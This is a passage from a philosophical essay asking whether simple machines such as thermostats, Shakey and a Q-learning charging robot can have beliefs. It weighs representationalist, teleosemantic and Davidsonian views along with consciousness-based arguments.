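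Representationalists can explain Schwitzgebel's in-between cases more easily. Geraldine, who denies that her son smokes marijuana but gets suspicious when he comes home late, might have stored two conflicting beliefs. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that people store their beliefs in separate fragments, which are used by different mental processes. They borrow an example from David Lewis, who once believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He presumably never considered all three beliefs at once.

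A machine could also store conflicting representations of the same fact. Suppose a pill-fetching robot keeps one file for navigation and another for answering nurses, and only the second was updated when the pills were moved from a drawer to a cupboard. The robot tells a nurse that the pills are in the cupboard, then rolls to the drawer. A list of its dispositions would describe this behavior accurately, but a description of the two files would also explain it and show an engineer what to repair.

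### Whether dispositions explain enough

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum generalize from that difference, objecting that dispositional theories describe what believers do without explaining it. A fragile glass doesn't break until something hits it. Similarly, they argue, a disposition to act doesn't produce an action until some mental event triggers it, and the obvious candidate is the activation of a representation. A dispositionalist could reply that whatever underlies the disposition causes the action. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum answer that in people, no particular part of the brain corresponds to a particular belief, so whatever underlies the disposition would have to be psychological. If it is a representation, the dispositionalist has conceded most of the argument.

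Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's clearest evidence is an old experiment on sorting cards. Some people had to make a pile of the spades and clubs, while others had to make a pile of the cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts. Both piles contain the same 26 cards, but people given the first instruction were much faster and made fewer mistakes. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain this by the form of what each group believed about the task. Someone given the negative instruction recognises a spade as a spade, and then has to translate this into "neither a diamond nor a heart" before she can place it. A dispositionalist can say that one belief is a disposition to sort quickly and the other a disposition to sort slowly, but still has to explain what produced the two dispositions.

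Schwitzgebel can accept that representations cause human dispositions and still deny that believing consists in having those representations. He treats personality traits, such as a hot temper, the same way. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum allow that traits help to explain and predict behaviour, but not as parts of a causal mechanism. They think beliefs are parts of the mechanism because beliefs serve as premises in inference, which is a causal process. The sorting experiment supports their view of human belief, but it doesn't rule out believers that work in some other way, such as the beings in Schwitzgebel's story of the schmeliefs.

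For simple machines, the details of Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's own theory matter more than this dispute. They are psychofunctionalists, which means they leave it to cognitive science to find out what relation to a representation makes it a belief. One of their main examples comes from a 1959 experiment. Volunteers spent time turning knobs, which was extremely boring, and the experimenters then asked them to tell the next volunteers that it was fun. Those paid one dollar for this lie later rated the task as more enjoyable than those paid twenty. On the usual explanation, twenty dollars was a good enough reason to lie. Those paid one dollar had lied for almost nothing, which conflicted with their belief that they were good people, so they came to believe that the task had been fun.

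When new information shows that a stored formula is false, Shakey simply deletes it and adds another, so it does not follow the laws of human belief change. If a state must obey those laws to be a belief, Shakey has no beliefs, however many formulas it stores. The laws might even require experience, because Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that information against a belief hurts. Representationalism therefore allows simple programs to have beliefs only if we specify loosely how a representation must be used, as Fodor's appeal to everyday psychology does.

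### What makes a formula about a box

Shakey's programmers could have written G47 instead of BOX1 everywhere, and the robot would have moved the same way. So the word "box" in the database can't be what makes the formula about a box, and a theory of content has to explain what does. According to *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics*, the most popular approach has been to look for the kind of physical correlations that information theory describes.

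Correlation alone cannot explain how a representation could be wrong. An older kind of thermostat contains a strip of two metals that shrink at different rates as they cool, so the strip bends and closes a switch. If a child holds a candle under the strip, it straightens, and its shape correlates just as well with its own temperature as before. We can call the strip wrong about the room only if it is supposed to indicate the room's temperature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes a family of theories that use functions, such as those of the systems that produce or use a representation, to explain what the representation is supposed to indicate.

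Fred Dretske thought a state acquires the relevant function through learning. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) sets out three conditions Dretske placed on action.

- Inner states of a certain type correlate with some feature of the environment.
- The system learns to produce a certain kind of output when it is in one of those states.
- It learns this partly because the states correlate with that feature.

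A bird that learns to eat red pellets meets all three conditions. Its visual system goes into a certain state when red pellets are in view. At first it pecks at all sorts of things, but red pellets taste good, so a connection forms between that visual state and pecking. From then on the bird uses the state as an indicator of red pellets, and Dretske was willing to call it a belief that red pellets are there. If a red bead later puts the bird into the same state, the belief is false. The third condition ensures that content makes a difference to behaviour. If the state had not correlated with red pellets, pecking in response to it would not have been rewarded, and the connection would never have formed.

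The metal strip meets only the first condition. It bends in the cold, and the bending turns on the heat, but the thermostat didn't learn to do this. An engineer who knew how the strip behaves attached it to the switch. The correlation between bending and temperature helps explain why the strip controls the furnace, but only because the engineer knew about it. The strip can misrepresent the room only by the engineer's standard.

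In *Machines, plants and animals* (1999), Dretske applied the same reasoning to the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Botanists say it does this to attract pollinators. Dretske objected, in a passage quoted in Bauer's *Normativity without Artifice* (2007), that the plants would change colour whether or not this attracted pollinators. For an action to be purposeful, it is not enough that the agent both thinks and acts, because "the thinking must explain the doing".

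Dennett asked why learning should be the only process that counts, when evolution and design also connect inner states to behaviour. One reply is that thermostats and plants would otherwise qualify as agents. Butlin finds this unsatisfying and suggests also requiring an agent to have some independence from what its designers knew. Dretske's remark about the gilia is also weaker than it looks. An individual plant would change colour even if no pollinators came, but there would probably be no such plants today if pollinators had never come to its ancestors' pale flowers.

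### A robot that learns when to charge

The bird example also applies to a very simple robot. Suppose a lamp in the hall lights up when the charger in the next room has power. The robot can detect whether the lamp is lit, and can drive to the charger or stay where it is. If it reaches a working charger, it can dock and score 10 points. It loses 2 points for arriving at a dead charger, and scores nothing for staying put or for the drive itself. Nobody has programmed it to respond to the lamp.

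Butlin describes a standard method by which such a robot could learn, called Q-learning. The robot stores an estimated value for each action in each situation. At first all the values are zero, and it acts at random. After each action it corrects the value:

new value = old value + ½ × (score + 0.9 × best value at the next step − old value)

The ½ sets how fast it learns, and the 0.9 makes later points count for slightly less. These are the values after each trip on which the lamp was lit and the robot docked:

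| Trip | Value of driving when the lamp is lit | Value of docking at a working charger |
|---|---|---|
| Before any trips | 0 | 0 |
| First | 0 | 5 |
| Second | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| Third | 4.5 | 8.75 |

Driving never scores anything by itself, but it gains value on the second trip because it leads to docking, which by then has a value of 5. One trip with the lamp unlit gives driving in that condition a value of −1. After that, a robot that always chooses the highest-valued action will go to the charger when the lamp is lit and stay put when it isn't.

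The robot now meets Dretske's conditions. Its lamp-detecting state correlates with a working charger, and that correlation is why the robot has learned to drive when it is in that state. If a fault leaves the lamp lit while the charger is dead, the robot drives there, loses 2 points, and the value of driving falls from 4.5 to 1.25. If the same thing happens again, the value falls to about −0.4, and the robot stops responding to the lamp. By contrast, holding a candle under the thermostat every day for a year would not change how its strip controls the furnace.

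The natural reading is that the robot was wrong about the charger and then corrected itself, but its state may have meant only that the lamp was lit, in which case the state was true all along. Both conditions held on every trip that taught the robot to drive. According to PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content*, the main objection to this family of theories is that functions are not determinate enough to fix one content rather than another.

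It is also debatable whether the robot's purpose is its own. An engineer decided that charging would score points, so the final goal came from her, but the connection between the lamp and driving did not. She might not even have known there was a lamp in the hall. Similarly, the bird didn't choose to like the taste of the pellets. If its purpose in pecking at red ones is still its own, it is hard to see why the robot's purpose in driving towards the charger isn't.

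Dretske himself would have resisted this. Butlin reports that in 1993 Dretske called genuine artificial intelligence impossible, because intelligence has to be a product of learning and nothing artificial can be. Butlin notes that this is surprising, since Dretske had written about learning in artificial neural networks. The charging robot seems to be a counterexample to the argument, because its learning procedure is artificial but what it learned depends on what happened to it in the hall.

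Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, learned to sort images into 1,000 categories. During training it presumably acquired an inner pattern that correlates with pictures of pandas, and the training preserved the link between this pattern and the label "panda" because of that correlation. All three conditions seem to hold, yet AlexNet doesn't pursue anything. Its label for one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. Butlin therefore requires an agent to learn in a way that is sensitive to how its outputs affect its later inputs. The charging robot meets this requirement, because driving became valuable only by leading to a place where it could dock. If beliefs are states that guide action, AlexNet may represent pandas without having beliefs about them.

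### Selection, and robots that copy what others learned

Millikan's theory gives a more definite answer about the lamp. She explains functions by a history of selection. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping helped earlier hearts to be passed on to descendants. She determines what a representation is about by looking at the systems that use it, which *A Study and Explanation of the Teleological Theory of Mental Content* contrasts with looking at whatever produced it. Roughly, a state represents the condition that had to hold for the systems using it to succeed in the usual way. The robot's driving routine succeeded on those trips because the charger had power, and a lit lamp would have been no use if the charger had been dead. The state therefore represents a working charger, and the faulty lamp led the robot into a genuine error.

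On this theory the metal strip can misrepresent too. Manufacturers keep making such strips because earlier ones turned the heat on in cold rooms and off in warm ones. When the candle straightens the strip, the furnace turns off, as it should in a warm room, but the room is not warm. The strip's function came from its makers and their customers, but Millikan would consider it no less real. However, the strip's state would be one of her mixed states, which describe and direct at once, rather than a belief. Morgan (2018), in *Mindless accuracy*, reports a widely held view that any state with content of its own is automatically psychological. That view is hard to combine with a theory of content based on selection, which would give such content to the state of a metal strip.

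Other philosophers doubt that selection produces real functions. Bauer discusses Davies, who argues that artifacts get their functions from their designers' intentions and that natural systems have no functions. If Davies is right, the thermostat's strip literally has a function but a bird's eye does not. An account of belief that rests on natural functions would then fail for birds and people, before machines were even considered. Bauer rejects this conclusion and develops an account in which standards of success and failure exist in nature without anyone having intended them.

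Requiring a history of learning also creates a difficulty when engineers copy machines. They could train one charging robot and load its learned values into a thousand more, which would immediately respond correctly to the lamp. The copies have not learned anything themselves, so under Dretske's three conditions they would have no beliefs about the charger. Philosophers discuss a similar problem using Swampman, an imaginary exact physical duplicate of a human being that forms by accident when lightning strikes a swamp. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* describes the common intuition that Swampman's states would have content, whereas the theories of Dretske and Millikan imply that they would not.

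Butlin accepts this result and holds that Swampman would not immediately be an agent. The result is harder to accept for the copied robots, which are not just a thought experiment. Millikan's theory can treat the two cases differently. The engineers copied the values because they had worked in the first robot, so the copied values inherit their functions, much as a chick's heart inherits its function from the hearts of earlier birds. Swampman inherits no functions because nobody copied him from anything. This makes Millikan's account the more plausible of the two for robots that share what one of them has learned.

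### Agents that keep their memories in English

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that some existing artificial systems have beliefs according to almost every leading theory of belief, including representationalism. They discuss language agents, programs that combine a large language model with a memory of what the agent has observed and planned. Their main example is the agents that Park and colleagues placed in a simulated town called Smallville in 2023. Each agent starts with a short description of its job, relationships and goals, and records its observations in English sentences. The language model selects the relevant observations, draws general conclusions from them, and writes a plan for the day.

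One agent's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It spoke to every resident of Smallville, invited them, and asked what they would like to do there. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that theorists who define belief by dispositions to act, or by successful interpretation, should accept that this agent had beliefs, since little else ties its conversations together. They also think the agents easily pass Fodor's test, because the stored sentences can be true or false, they help cause what the agents do, and the program uses them much as everyday psychology would lead us to expect. They say the agents have a language of thought, which is English. They hold that wellbeing may require only states such as beliefs and desires, not consciousness, and conclude that existing agents may already have it.

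They concede that on Schwitzgebel's theory, an agent without experiences is at best a borderline believer. They also concede that a psychofunctionalist, who takes the role of belief from the science of the human mind, may refuse to grant these agents any beliefs because their internal workings are so unlike ours. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's version of representationalism is psychofunctionalist, so representationalists do not fully agree.

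The appeal to English is also less decisive than it sounds. A sentence in a text file can be true or false simply because people who read English understand it, as can a sentence in a diary that nobody opens. Better evidence is that the agent acts on its sentences in ways that fit their meaning. If someone edited its memory to say that the party was in the park instead of the café, we would expect the agent to go to the park, just as Shakey would have gone to room 3. That is enough for Fodor's test, but Dretske would still ask whether the agent learned to use its sentences because of what they indicate. The language model learned to use the word "café" from human writing, where the word already had a meaning.

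Butlin argued in 2022 that language models trained only to predict the next word are not agents. During that training their outputs don't affect their later inputs, so they can't learn to say one thing for the sake of what follows. He allowed that such a model could become part of an agent if the whole system also evaluated the situations its outputs might lead to and chose its outputs accordingly. The Smallville agents come fairly close to this, since they make plans that promote their goals and revise them as things happen. But no training in Smallville shaped how they plan, so by Butlin's standard the charging robot, which stores only a few numbers, is more clearly an agent than the Smallville agent that planned the party.

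## Why some philosophers deny that simple machines have beliefs

The charging robot uses the hall lamp as a sign of a working charger, can be wrong about the charger, and stops responding to the lamp after enough wasted trips. Some philosophers would still deny that it believes anything. Donald Davidson, John McDowell and Gareth Evans proposed conditions on thought that a machine could fail to meet even if it had experiences. Others hold that the robot has no beliefs because it has no experiences.

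Some of these arguments, if sound, would show that a simple machine has no beliefs. Others would show only that there is no fact about exactly what it believes, which is a lesser problem and one people also have to some extent.

### The dog at the wrong tree

In *Racionalne životinje*, a translation of his essay "Rational Animals", Davidson discusses a story by Norman Malcolm in which a dog chases a cat towards an oak. At the last moment the cat swerves and runs up a maple, but the dog doesn't notice. It puts its paws on the oak and barks into the branches. Malcolm thought that anyone watching would say the dog thinks the cat went up the oak, and would almost certainly be right.

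Davidson considers a dog that seems to believe a cat went up an oak tree, and asks what exactly the dog believes. Suppose the oak is also the oldest tree in sight. A person could believe that the cat went up the oak without believing that it went up the oldest tree in sight, and we could ask her whether she believes both. With the dog, it is hard even to make sense of the question. Davidson argues that we cannot avoid the question by saying only that the dog believes, of that particular tree, that the cat went up it. The dog must still think of the tree in some way, and thinking of it as a tree takes many general beliefs, such as that trees grow, need soil and water, have leaves or needles, and burn. No single one of these beliefs is required, but without a good number of them we have no reason to say that the dog's belief is about a tree.

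On Donald Davidson's view, nothing can have just one belief. Each belief belongs to a dense network of others, which must be mostly true and consistent. People can believe irrational things, but only against a background of beliefs that make sense together.

A thermostat has nothing like this network of beliefs. McCarthy attributes three possible beliefs to it, all about the temperature and none about what a room is. A program with a database can come closer. Shakey had information about boxes, rooms and what happens when it pushes something through a door, and its programmers could have added that boxes are solid and that cardboard burns. Each addition would let the planner infer more and would rule out some interpretations of BOX1. Davidson allows for borderline cases, but he thinks there is a very large difference between having some beliefs and having none.

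The need for a network of related beliefs is a better argument against definite content than against belief. The dog's state may be a belief even if our words describe it badly. An ape that fishes termites out of a mound may not distinguish termites from ants as we do, but experimenters can find out what it treats alike and then describe its belief. We can attribute a thought that we can't think ourselves, as most people can with some of Einstein's. Similarly, we can say that a robot vacuum takes a patch of floor to be blocked and does not distinguish an armchair from a crate.

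### Surprise and the idea of a mistake

Davidson did not think the need for a network of beliefs was enough to prove that belief requires language. He also had to answer the objection that we explain what animals do by attributing beliefs to them, and often have no other practical way to explain it. He replies with the example of a heat-seeking missile. Someone who knows nothing about missiles may have no better explanation of its path than that it wants to destroy an aeroplane and believes that turning will help. This explanation would be reasonable but wrong. The missile moves as it does because people with that desire and that belief built it to do so.

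The missile example shows that a useful attribution of belief can be false, which is a problem for Dennett. It is less of a problem for someone who attributes beliefs to the charging robot after examining how it works. The robot's designers may never have known there was a lamp in the hall, so their beliefs don't explain why the robot drives off when the lamp is lit.

Davidson's main argument has two premises, which *Some More Thoughts About Thought and Talk* (2002) sets out in nearly these words:

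1. To have beliefs, one must have the concept of belief.
2. To have the concept of belief, one must interpret what others say.
3. So a creature without language has no beliefs.

Davidson defends the first premise by considering surprise. A man believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds none. Davidson thinks that if the man is surprised, he recognises that his belief was false. He therefore understands that a belief can be true or false, and that whether the coin is there doesn't depend on what he believes.

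Donald Weiss tried to show that a creature without language could have beliefs and reflect on them. He imagined Arthur, a sort of superdog from another planet, who lives alone on Earth and works metal in a fire. One day Arthur heats a new metal and cannot bend it. He paces, sits still for fifteen minutes, then jumps up, builds a much bigger fire and bends the metal. Davidson agrees that if Arthur was surprised, he had beliefs and reflected on them, but he thinks Weiss's description of Arthur's movements assumes what Weiss needs to prove.

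This defence doesn't show that having beliefs requires being able to be surprised in Davidson's sense, even if such surprise requires the concept of belief. The 2002 article also criticises the defence of both premises as too compressed to be convincing.

A thermostat could not meet Davidson's condition. When a child takes the candle away, the thermostat only follows the new reading. The pill-fetching robot is a harder case, because it starts a search when it finds the drawer empty. Davidson could say that it has only replaced one record with another, without a notion that the old record was wrong. But an engineer could make the robot log each record that turned out to be false and use that log to decide when to check a record before setting off. A program with a database could store sentences about its own errors in the same way, without interpreting what anyone says.

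Whether this would amount to a concept of belief depends on how much the concept involves. Roskies argues that Davidson's argument fails however "concept of belief" is understood. If having the concept means understanding that people have beliefs and that these can be false, it may well require language, but we have good reason to attribute beliefs to children before they understand this. If it only means distinguishing how things seem from how they are, the claim that belief requires the concept is more plausible, but the claim that the concept requires language is not. According to Roskies, the premises are all true only if "concept of belief" changes meaning between them, and then the conclusion doesn't follow. *Animals, thoughts and concepts* also rejects this part of Davidson's case, but accepts that his points about concepts and the network help to show how far thought requires language.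 It argues that animals can have simple thoughts.

If Davidson's argument worked, it would show that thermostats and small robots have no beliefs. He declined to judge computers in general, and left open whether their origin is the only thing that keeps them from being rational.

### Appreciating reasons and recombining thoughts

McDowell requires a believer to be in what philosophers call the space of reasons, meaning that it can recognize one thing as a reason to believe or do another. Cold air changes a thermostat's state, but the thermostat cannot weigh its reading against other evidence, such as the sight of a child holding a candle near it.

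Suppose a program stores each conclusion with the sentences it was inferred from. It concludes that the pills are in the cupboard because a nurse typed that they were. Later it learns that she was thinking of a different ward, so it deletes her message and withdraws the conclusion. The program responds to the loss of a reason, but McDowell would deny that it appreciates reasons. It is hard to say what else appreciation requires. If it requires the ability to ask whether a reason is a good one, the program could store sentences about which sources are reliable and use them to check its conclusions. If it requires a feeling of being rationally compelled, McDowell's condition requires experience after all.

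Evans's Generality Constraint, which Carruthers considered in connection with bees, is easier to test because it requires only that a thinker can recombine the parts of its thoughts. The constraint counts against the thermostat, whose states have no parts to recombine, since no part of the bent strip represents the room separately from the cold. It doesn't count against Shakey, whose program stores sentences. Shakey can store INROOM(BOX1, ROOM2) and INROOM(SHAKEY, ROOM1), so it can also form INROOM(BOX1, ROOM1) and INROOM(SHAKEY, ROOM2). It may even satisfy the constraint more fully than people do, because its notation also allows INROOM(ROOM1, BOX1), which would mean that the room is inside the box.

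Critics object that Davidson's and McDowell's conditions also exclude infants and animals. Davidson accepts this and puts a week-old child in the same category as a snail, though the child will probably become rational in time. He answers the charge that he favours human beings by saying that he is only describing our concepts, and he sees no reason to treat creatures without thought less kindly.

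The objection is strong in the case of the dog, because the obvious explanation for its barking up the wrong tree is that it was mistaken about the cat. The objection is weaker for machines. Davidson notes that animals behave much more like us than missiles do, and that we often have no better way to explain what animals do than by attributing beliefs to them. We do have a better explanation of what a thermostat does. Someone could reject Davidson's conditions because of the dog and still agree with Bennett that the thermostat has no beliefs.

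### The subject and its parts

Sara Worley argues that we should not attribute beliefs to a computer of the present day, because it has no experiences. Something in a person's brain represents the pattern of light on her retina, but she has no beliefs about that pattern. The information is in a part of her and does not belong to her as a subject. Worley's argument runs as follows:

1. A state that represents something is a belief only if its content belongs to the subject, and not merely to one of the subject's parts.
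2. We cannot distinguish the two kinds of content without referring to experience. Neither functional roles nor Dennett's patterns of behaviour can do it.
3. Present-day computers have no experiences.
4. So we should not attribute beliefs to them.

In *Consciousness, belief, and the group mind hypothesis*, Overgaard and Salice (2019) use an example from Stephen Stich that makes the first premise plausible. English speakers can tell at once that "Many times have I told him" is grammatical. They may have an internal state that represents the rule for when a verb can come before its subject, but most of them would have no view if asked whether they believed the rule. A grammarian who has learned the rule does believe it. Stich called states like the ordinary speaker's subdoxastic, meaning roughly "below the level of belief".

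Someone who thinks belief doesn't require experience should accept the first premise and reject the second. Stich himself pointed out that subdoxastic states are largely cut off from a person's beliefs, whereas her beliefs are connected to one another by many possible inferences. The program McCarthy proposed would have a similar division between the 786,432 numbers from the camera and the sentences about objects. It could use the numbers to work out what was in front of it, and the sentences to pursue whatever goal it had. It is natural to say that the sentences belong to the whole program, and we can say this without mentioning experience.

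Overgaard and Salice doubt that isolation is what matters. They see no reason in principle why a subdoxastic state couldn't have a wide network of unconscious connections. But suppose the rule guided how an ordinary speaker marked essays, which of two editors she hired and how she bet on a grammar quiz, although she could say nothing about it when asked. It would no longer be obvious that she didn't believe the rule, and she would at least be a strong candidate for belief* in it.

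This answer does not work for the thermostat, because its reading has only one use and so gives us no grounds for saying that the information belongs to the thermostat and not just to the sensor. Worley's conclusion does not depend on doubts about content. On her argument, a state in a computer could have definite content and still not be a belief.

### What a thought presents its object as

Searle's argument, by contrast, is about content. Lois Lane believes that Superman can fly but not that Clark Kent can, although they are the same man. As Searle puts it, she thinks of him under one aspect and not the other. The aspects of a thought, he says in a passage that Schiller, in *Phenomenal Dispositions*, quotes, "must matter to the agent". From this starting point he argues:

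1. Every mental state that is about something represents it under some aspect.
2. Only consciousness can explain how a state comes to have an aspect of its own, as opposed to one that an outside observer reads into it.
3. So an unconscious state has an aspect of its own only if it could become conscious.
4. No state of a simple machine could become conscious.
5. So a simple machine has no states that are really about anything, and therefore no beliefs.

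The best reply is that a machine can show the same pattern as Lois Lane. Suppose a hospital robot has separate symbols, NOVAK and BED4, and nobody has told it that Mrs Novak is the patient in bed 4. It stores the information that NOVAK is allergic to penicillin. It refuses to deliver penicillin ordered for Mrs Novak but delivers penicillin ordered for bed 4. Once someone adds the information that Mrs Novak is the patient in bed 4, it refuses both orders. The two separate symbols explain why the robot first treated the orders differently, without any appeal to consciousness.

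Searle could answer that the symbols explain why there are two aspects but not which aspects they are. BED4 might stand for a bed, its occupant, or a spot on the ward. There are also mathematical results on how many rival sets of beliefs and goals fit the same behaviour. This is a fair point against the robot, but it also raises a question about people. Searle allows that Harry believes plaid ties are hideous while he is asleep, because the belief could become conscious. Presumably something in Harry's brain determines, even then, that he would think of the ties as plaid and not as his uncle's favourite kind. If an arrangement in his brain can fix an aspect before the conscious thought occurs, we need a reason to deny that an arrangement in a robot could do so. Searle's reason is that only Harry's arrangement can lead to a conscious thought, but this repeats the second premise.

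Searle concludes that a machine has no beliefs, but the possibility of several readings supports only the weaker conclusion that its beliefs lack definite content. To reach the stronger conclusion, he needs the first premise to imply that a state without a definite aspect is about nothing. Malcolm's dog is a reason to doubt this, because the dog was clearly wrong about something even though it is hard to say how it thought of the oak.

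### Experience as the source of content

Defenders of phenomenal intentionality make a more general claim about where content comes from. Mendelovici, in *Beliefs as Self-Verifying Fictions*, applies it to belief. As an argument against machines, it would go like this:

1. The most basic way for a state to be about something is through what it is like to be in that state.
2. If any other state has content, it gets that content at least partly from states of the basic kind.
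3. A simple machine is never in a state of the basic kind.
4. So its states have no content except what conscious beings lend them.

In support of the first premise, Mendelovici says it seems inconceivable that someone could have a bluish experience without already representing blueness. Philosophers also imagine a brain in a vat that has experiences like ours but no interesting causal connection to the things around it. The brain still seems to represent the world as being a certain way.

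These examples suggest that experience is enough for content. To support the second premise, that content requires experience, defenders rely more on the failings of other theories. Surfaces that reflect light in certain ways reliably cause experiences of colour, but the experiences seem to represent simple colours rather than ways of reflecting light. Other theories also leave content indeterminate where it seems to be definite. For example, the charging robot's state could mean that the lamp is lit or that the charger has power.

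However, experience also seems to supply too little content for many human beliefs. Someone who thinks that the mental supervenes on the physical may have in mind only the word "supervenes", an image of one thing above another and a vague sense of dependence. Mendelovici holds that people ascribe the rest of the content to themselves. She compares this to saying "Let the salt shaker stand for the getaway car", which makes the shaker stand for the car, at least for the speaker. In her view, standing beliefs get all their content this way. By the same reasoning, BOX1 stands for a box for Shakey's programmers but not for Shakey, because Shakey doesn't take anything to stand for anything.

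Someone who thinks that belief does not require experience can reply with Mendelovici's own example. On her account, one way to ascribe content to oneself is to be disposed to treat a thin conscious thought as a placeholder for something richer. In the example, the disposition accounts for most of the content, and the word and the image contribute so little that it is unclear why a system without them must have no content at all. Shakey similarly uses the symbol BOX1 to reach further information about the box. Mendelovici would answer that Shakey has no conscious thought, but the dispute is about whether content must originate in conscious thought. Millikan's theory, a direct rival to the second premise, assigns content to the charging robot's state without mentioning experience.

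If all four steps are correct, a simple machine has at most borrowed content, and so no beliefs of its own. But the argument from indeterminacy shows at most that the content of the robot's state is less definite than that of an experience, so the robot could still have an imprecise belief about the charger.

### The madman who does nothing about it

Smithies argues against functionalism by describing a man called Karl, who feels convinced that an impostor has replaced his spouse. Real people with Capgras delusion also feel convinced of something like this. In Karl's case, however, the feeling has none of the usual effects of a belief. It doesn't make him anxious, and he has no inclination to call the police. Smithies gives a general argument that Karl nevertheless believes it:

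1. All feelings of conviction, and all dispositions to have them, are subject to the standards of rationality that govern beliefs.
2. All mental states that are subject to those standards are beliefs.
3. So all feelings of conviction, and all dispositions to have them, are beliefs.

The first premise explains why Karl is irrational. He has little evidence for what he feels convinced of, and he doesn't act on that conviction. If he were only imagining an impostor, neither fact would make him irrational.

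Lewis had anticipated madmen of this kind. He held that a madman's state can be a belief if it is of the same physical kind as a state that normally plays the role of belief in people like him. Smithies replies with a mad Martian who is the only member of his kind. There are no normal Martians to compare him with, so on Lewis's view he has no beliefs. Lewis admitted this was counterintuitive, but saw no better option for a functionalist.

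His solution works rather well for machines, since factories make them in large numbers. If a fault stops a robot vacuum from using its map, we can still compare it with others of the same model, which use their maps to get round the furniture. A single prototype whose map never affected anything would be like the solitary Martian, and few people would insist that it had beliefs.

Even if Smithies is right that Karl, the madman, has a belief, the case shows only that feeling convinced is enough for belief, not that it is necessary. A functionalist could grant this and hold that one can have a belief either by feeling convinced or by being in a state with the right functional role.

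This position is somewhat untidy, because its defenders must explain what makes both of these states beliefs. Smithies can say that all beliefs are subject to standards of rationality, and he might add that no such standards apply to a robot vacuum. When a vacuum ignores its sensors, we have it repaired rather than blame it. But we do say that its map is wrong, and that it should have corrected the map when it detected clear floor. Perhaps this "should" expresses only what its makers intended, whereas Karl's failure is a failure of reason. That would be a real difference, but the story about Karl doesn't establish it. The story also has no bearing on whether a machine's states have definite content.

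### Groups that believe what no member believes

Schiller distinguishes three ways defenders of phenomenal intentionality can treat a sleeping person's beliefs. They can deny that these beliefs have content, claim that the beliefs have an experiential character, or say that the beliefs are dispositions to make conscious judgements. He reports that most take the last option. Overgaard and Salice also hold that belief requires a disposition to judge, but they do not rely on a theory of where content comes from. They argue against philosophers who think groups can have beliefs even though groups have no experiences of their own.

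Margaret Gilbert holds that a group can believe something although every member personally believes the opposite. Suppose a three-member hospital board will buy a drug only if it is safe, effective and affordable. Each member rejects a different one of these claims and accepts the other two, so each claim passes by two votes to one. The board's position is then that the drug is safe, effective and affordable, although no member believes this. The board acts on that position by ordering the drug, training staff to use it and defending the purchase to the press.

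Such a board is in much the same position as a robot with a database. It stores information, draws conclusions and acts on them, and there is apparently nothing it is like to be it. Overgaard and Salice argue that if there really is nothing it is like to be the board, it has no beliefs:

1. To believe something, one must take it to be true.
2. To take something to be true, one must be disposed to judge consciously that it is.
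3. A conscious judgement of this kind involves phenomenal consciousness.
4. So if groups have no phenomenal consciousness, they have no beliefs.

The disposition has to belong to whoever has the belief, so it makes no difference that a group's members are conscious. Overgaard and Salice take the premise that groups lack experiences from their opponents, and leave open that groups might be conscious.

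They defend the second premise by arguing against other explanations of what it is to take something to be true. Representing it as true isn't enough. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, a person's visual system represents two lines as unequal even when she knows they are the same length. A readiness to draw conclusions from it isn't enough either, since someone can work out what follows from a claim she rejects. Acting as if it were true is also not enough. They borrow William Alston's example of a military commander who has no reliable reports about the enemy. He assumes that the enemy has taken a nearby hill and gives the orders that make most sense if it has. He might act just like someone who believed this, yet have no settled view.

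The commander is their best example, but he would probably act differently from a believer in other circumstances. Ramsey's walker was willing to go further out of her way to ask for directions if she was less sure of her road. Similarly, the commander would give up more to have a scout look at the hill than someone who was certain the enemy was there, and he would change his orders more readily after a weak report to the contrary. We could test in the same way whether a robot merely assumes that the pills are in the drawer, by measuring how much time or battery power it will use to check first.

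Overgaard and Salice also argue for the premise directly. Suppose a woman is awake and alert, her memory is working well, and she carefully considers whether something is so. If it still doesn't seem true to her, they think it incoherent to insist that she believes it. They compare her to someone who never enjoys the taste of chili, whatever is happening in the pleasure centres of her brain. This argument is persuasive about people, though Schiller describes a possible exception. Tom leaves his office keys on an exercise bike and sets off for his office as usual. Schiller argues that Tom believes the keys are in his pocket, since he intends to unlock the door and knows he needs them. But if the thought of the keys occurred to him, he would judge that they were not in his pocket. The case isn't decisive, because one could also say that Tom is walking there out of habit, without any belief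 about where the keys are.

The direct argument is less persuasive about a robot, because a woman who considers a claim and doesn't find it true has failed a test that a robot without experiences can't take. Overgaard and Salice reply to a similar objection from Gilbert, who holds that the conditions for a group's belief may differ from those for a person's. They argue that if the conditions are easier for groups, states in people that meet the easier conditions must also count as beliefs, and the ordinary speaker will then believe the rule of grammar. But the conditions need not be so easy. If a belief must be available for many different goals, the board's position on the drug can qualify even if the speaker's rule doesn't.

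Defenders of group belief can also question the third premise. Ned Block distinguished phenomenal consciousness from access consciousness, which a state has if its content is broadcast throughout a system and ready for use in reasoning and action. They might argue that a conscious judgement requires only access consciousness, which groups and robots could have. Overgaard and Salice answer that information can be ready for use without anyone using it. A man's belief about penguins can become available to the rest of his mind without his thinking about penguins. Adding a second available state that represents the first doesn't help, because he might not be using that one either.

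Overgaard and Salice are right that information can be available without being used. But Shakey's planner does use information when it reads INROOM(BOX1, ROOM2) and works out a route from it. Shakey still lacks an experience of judging that the box is in room 2, but Overgaard and Salice admit they have not shown that only experience could turn availability into conscious access. They leave it to their opponents to find an alternative, though opponents who never accepted that belief requires conscious access don't need one.

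Overgaard and Salice conclude that groups without experiences have no beliefs. They are still willing to suppose that thermostats, and therefore sports teams, have states that represent things, and they allow that groups may have something like subdoxastic states. On their view, a pill-fetching robot could have a record that was definitely about the second drawer, use it to plan, and be wrong about where the pills were. But if the robot had no experiences, they would not call the record a belief, because it would never seem true to the robot that the pills were in that drawer.

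## Whether beliefs can be attributed to any machine at all

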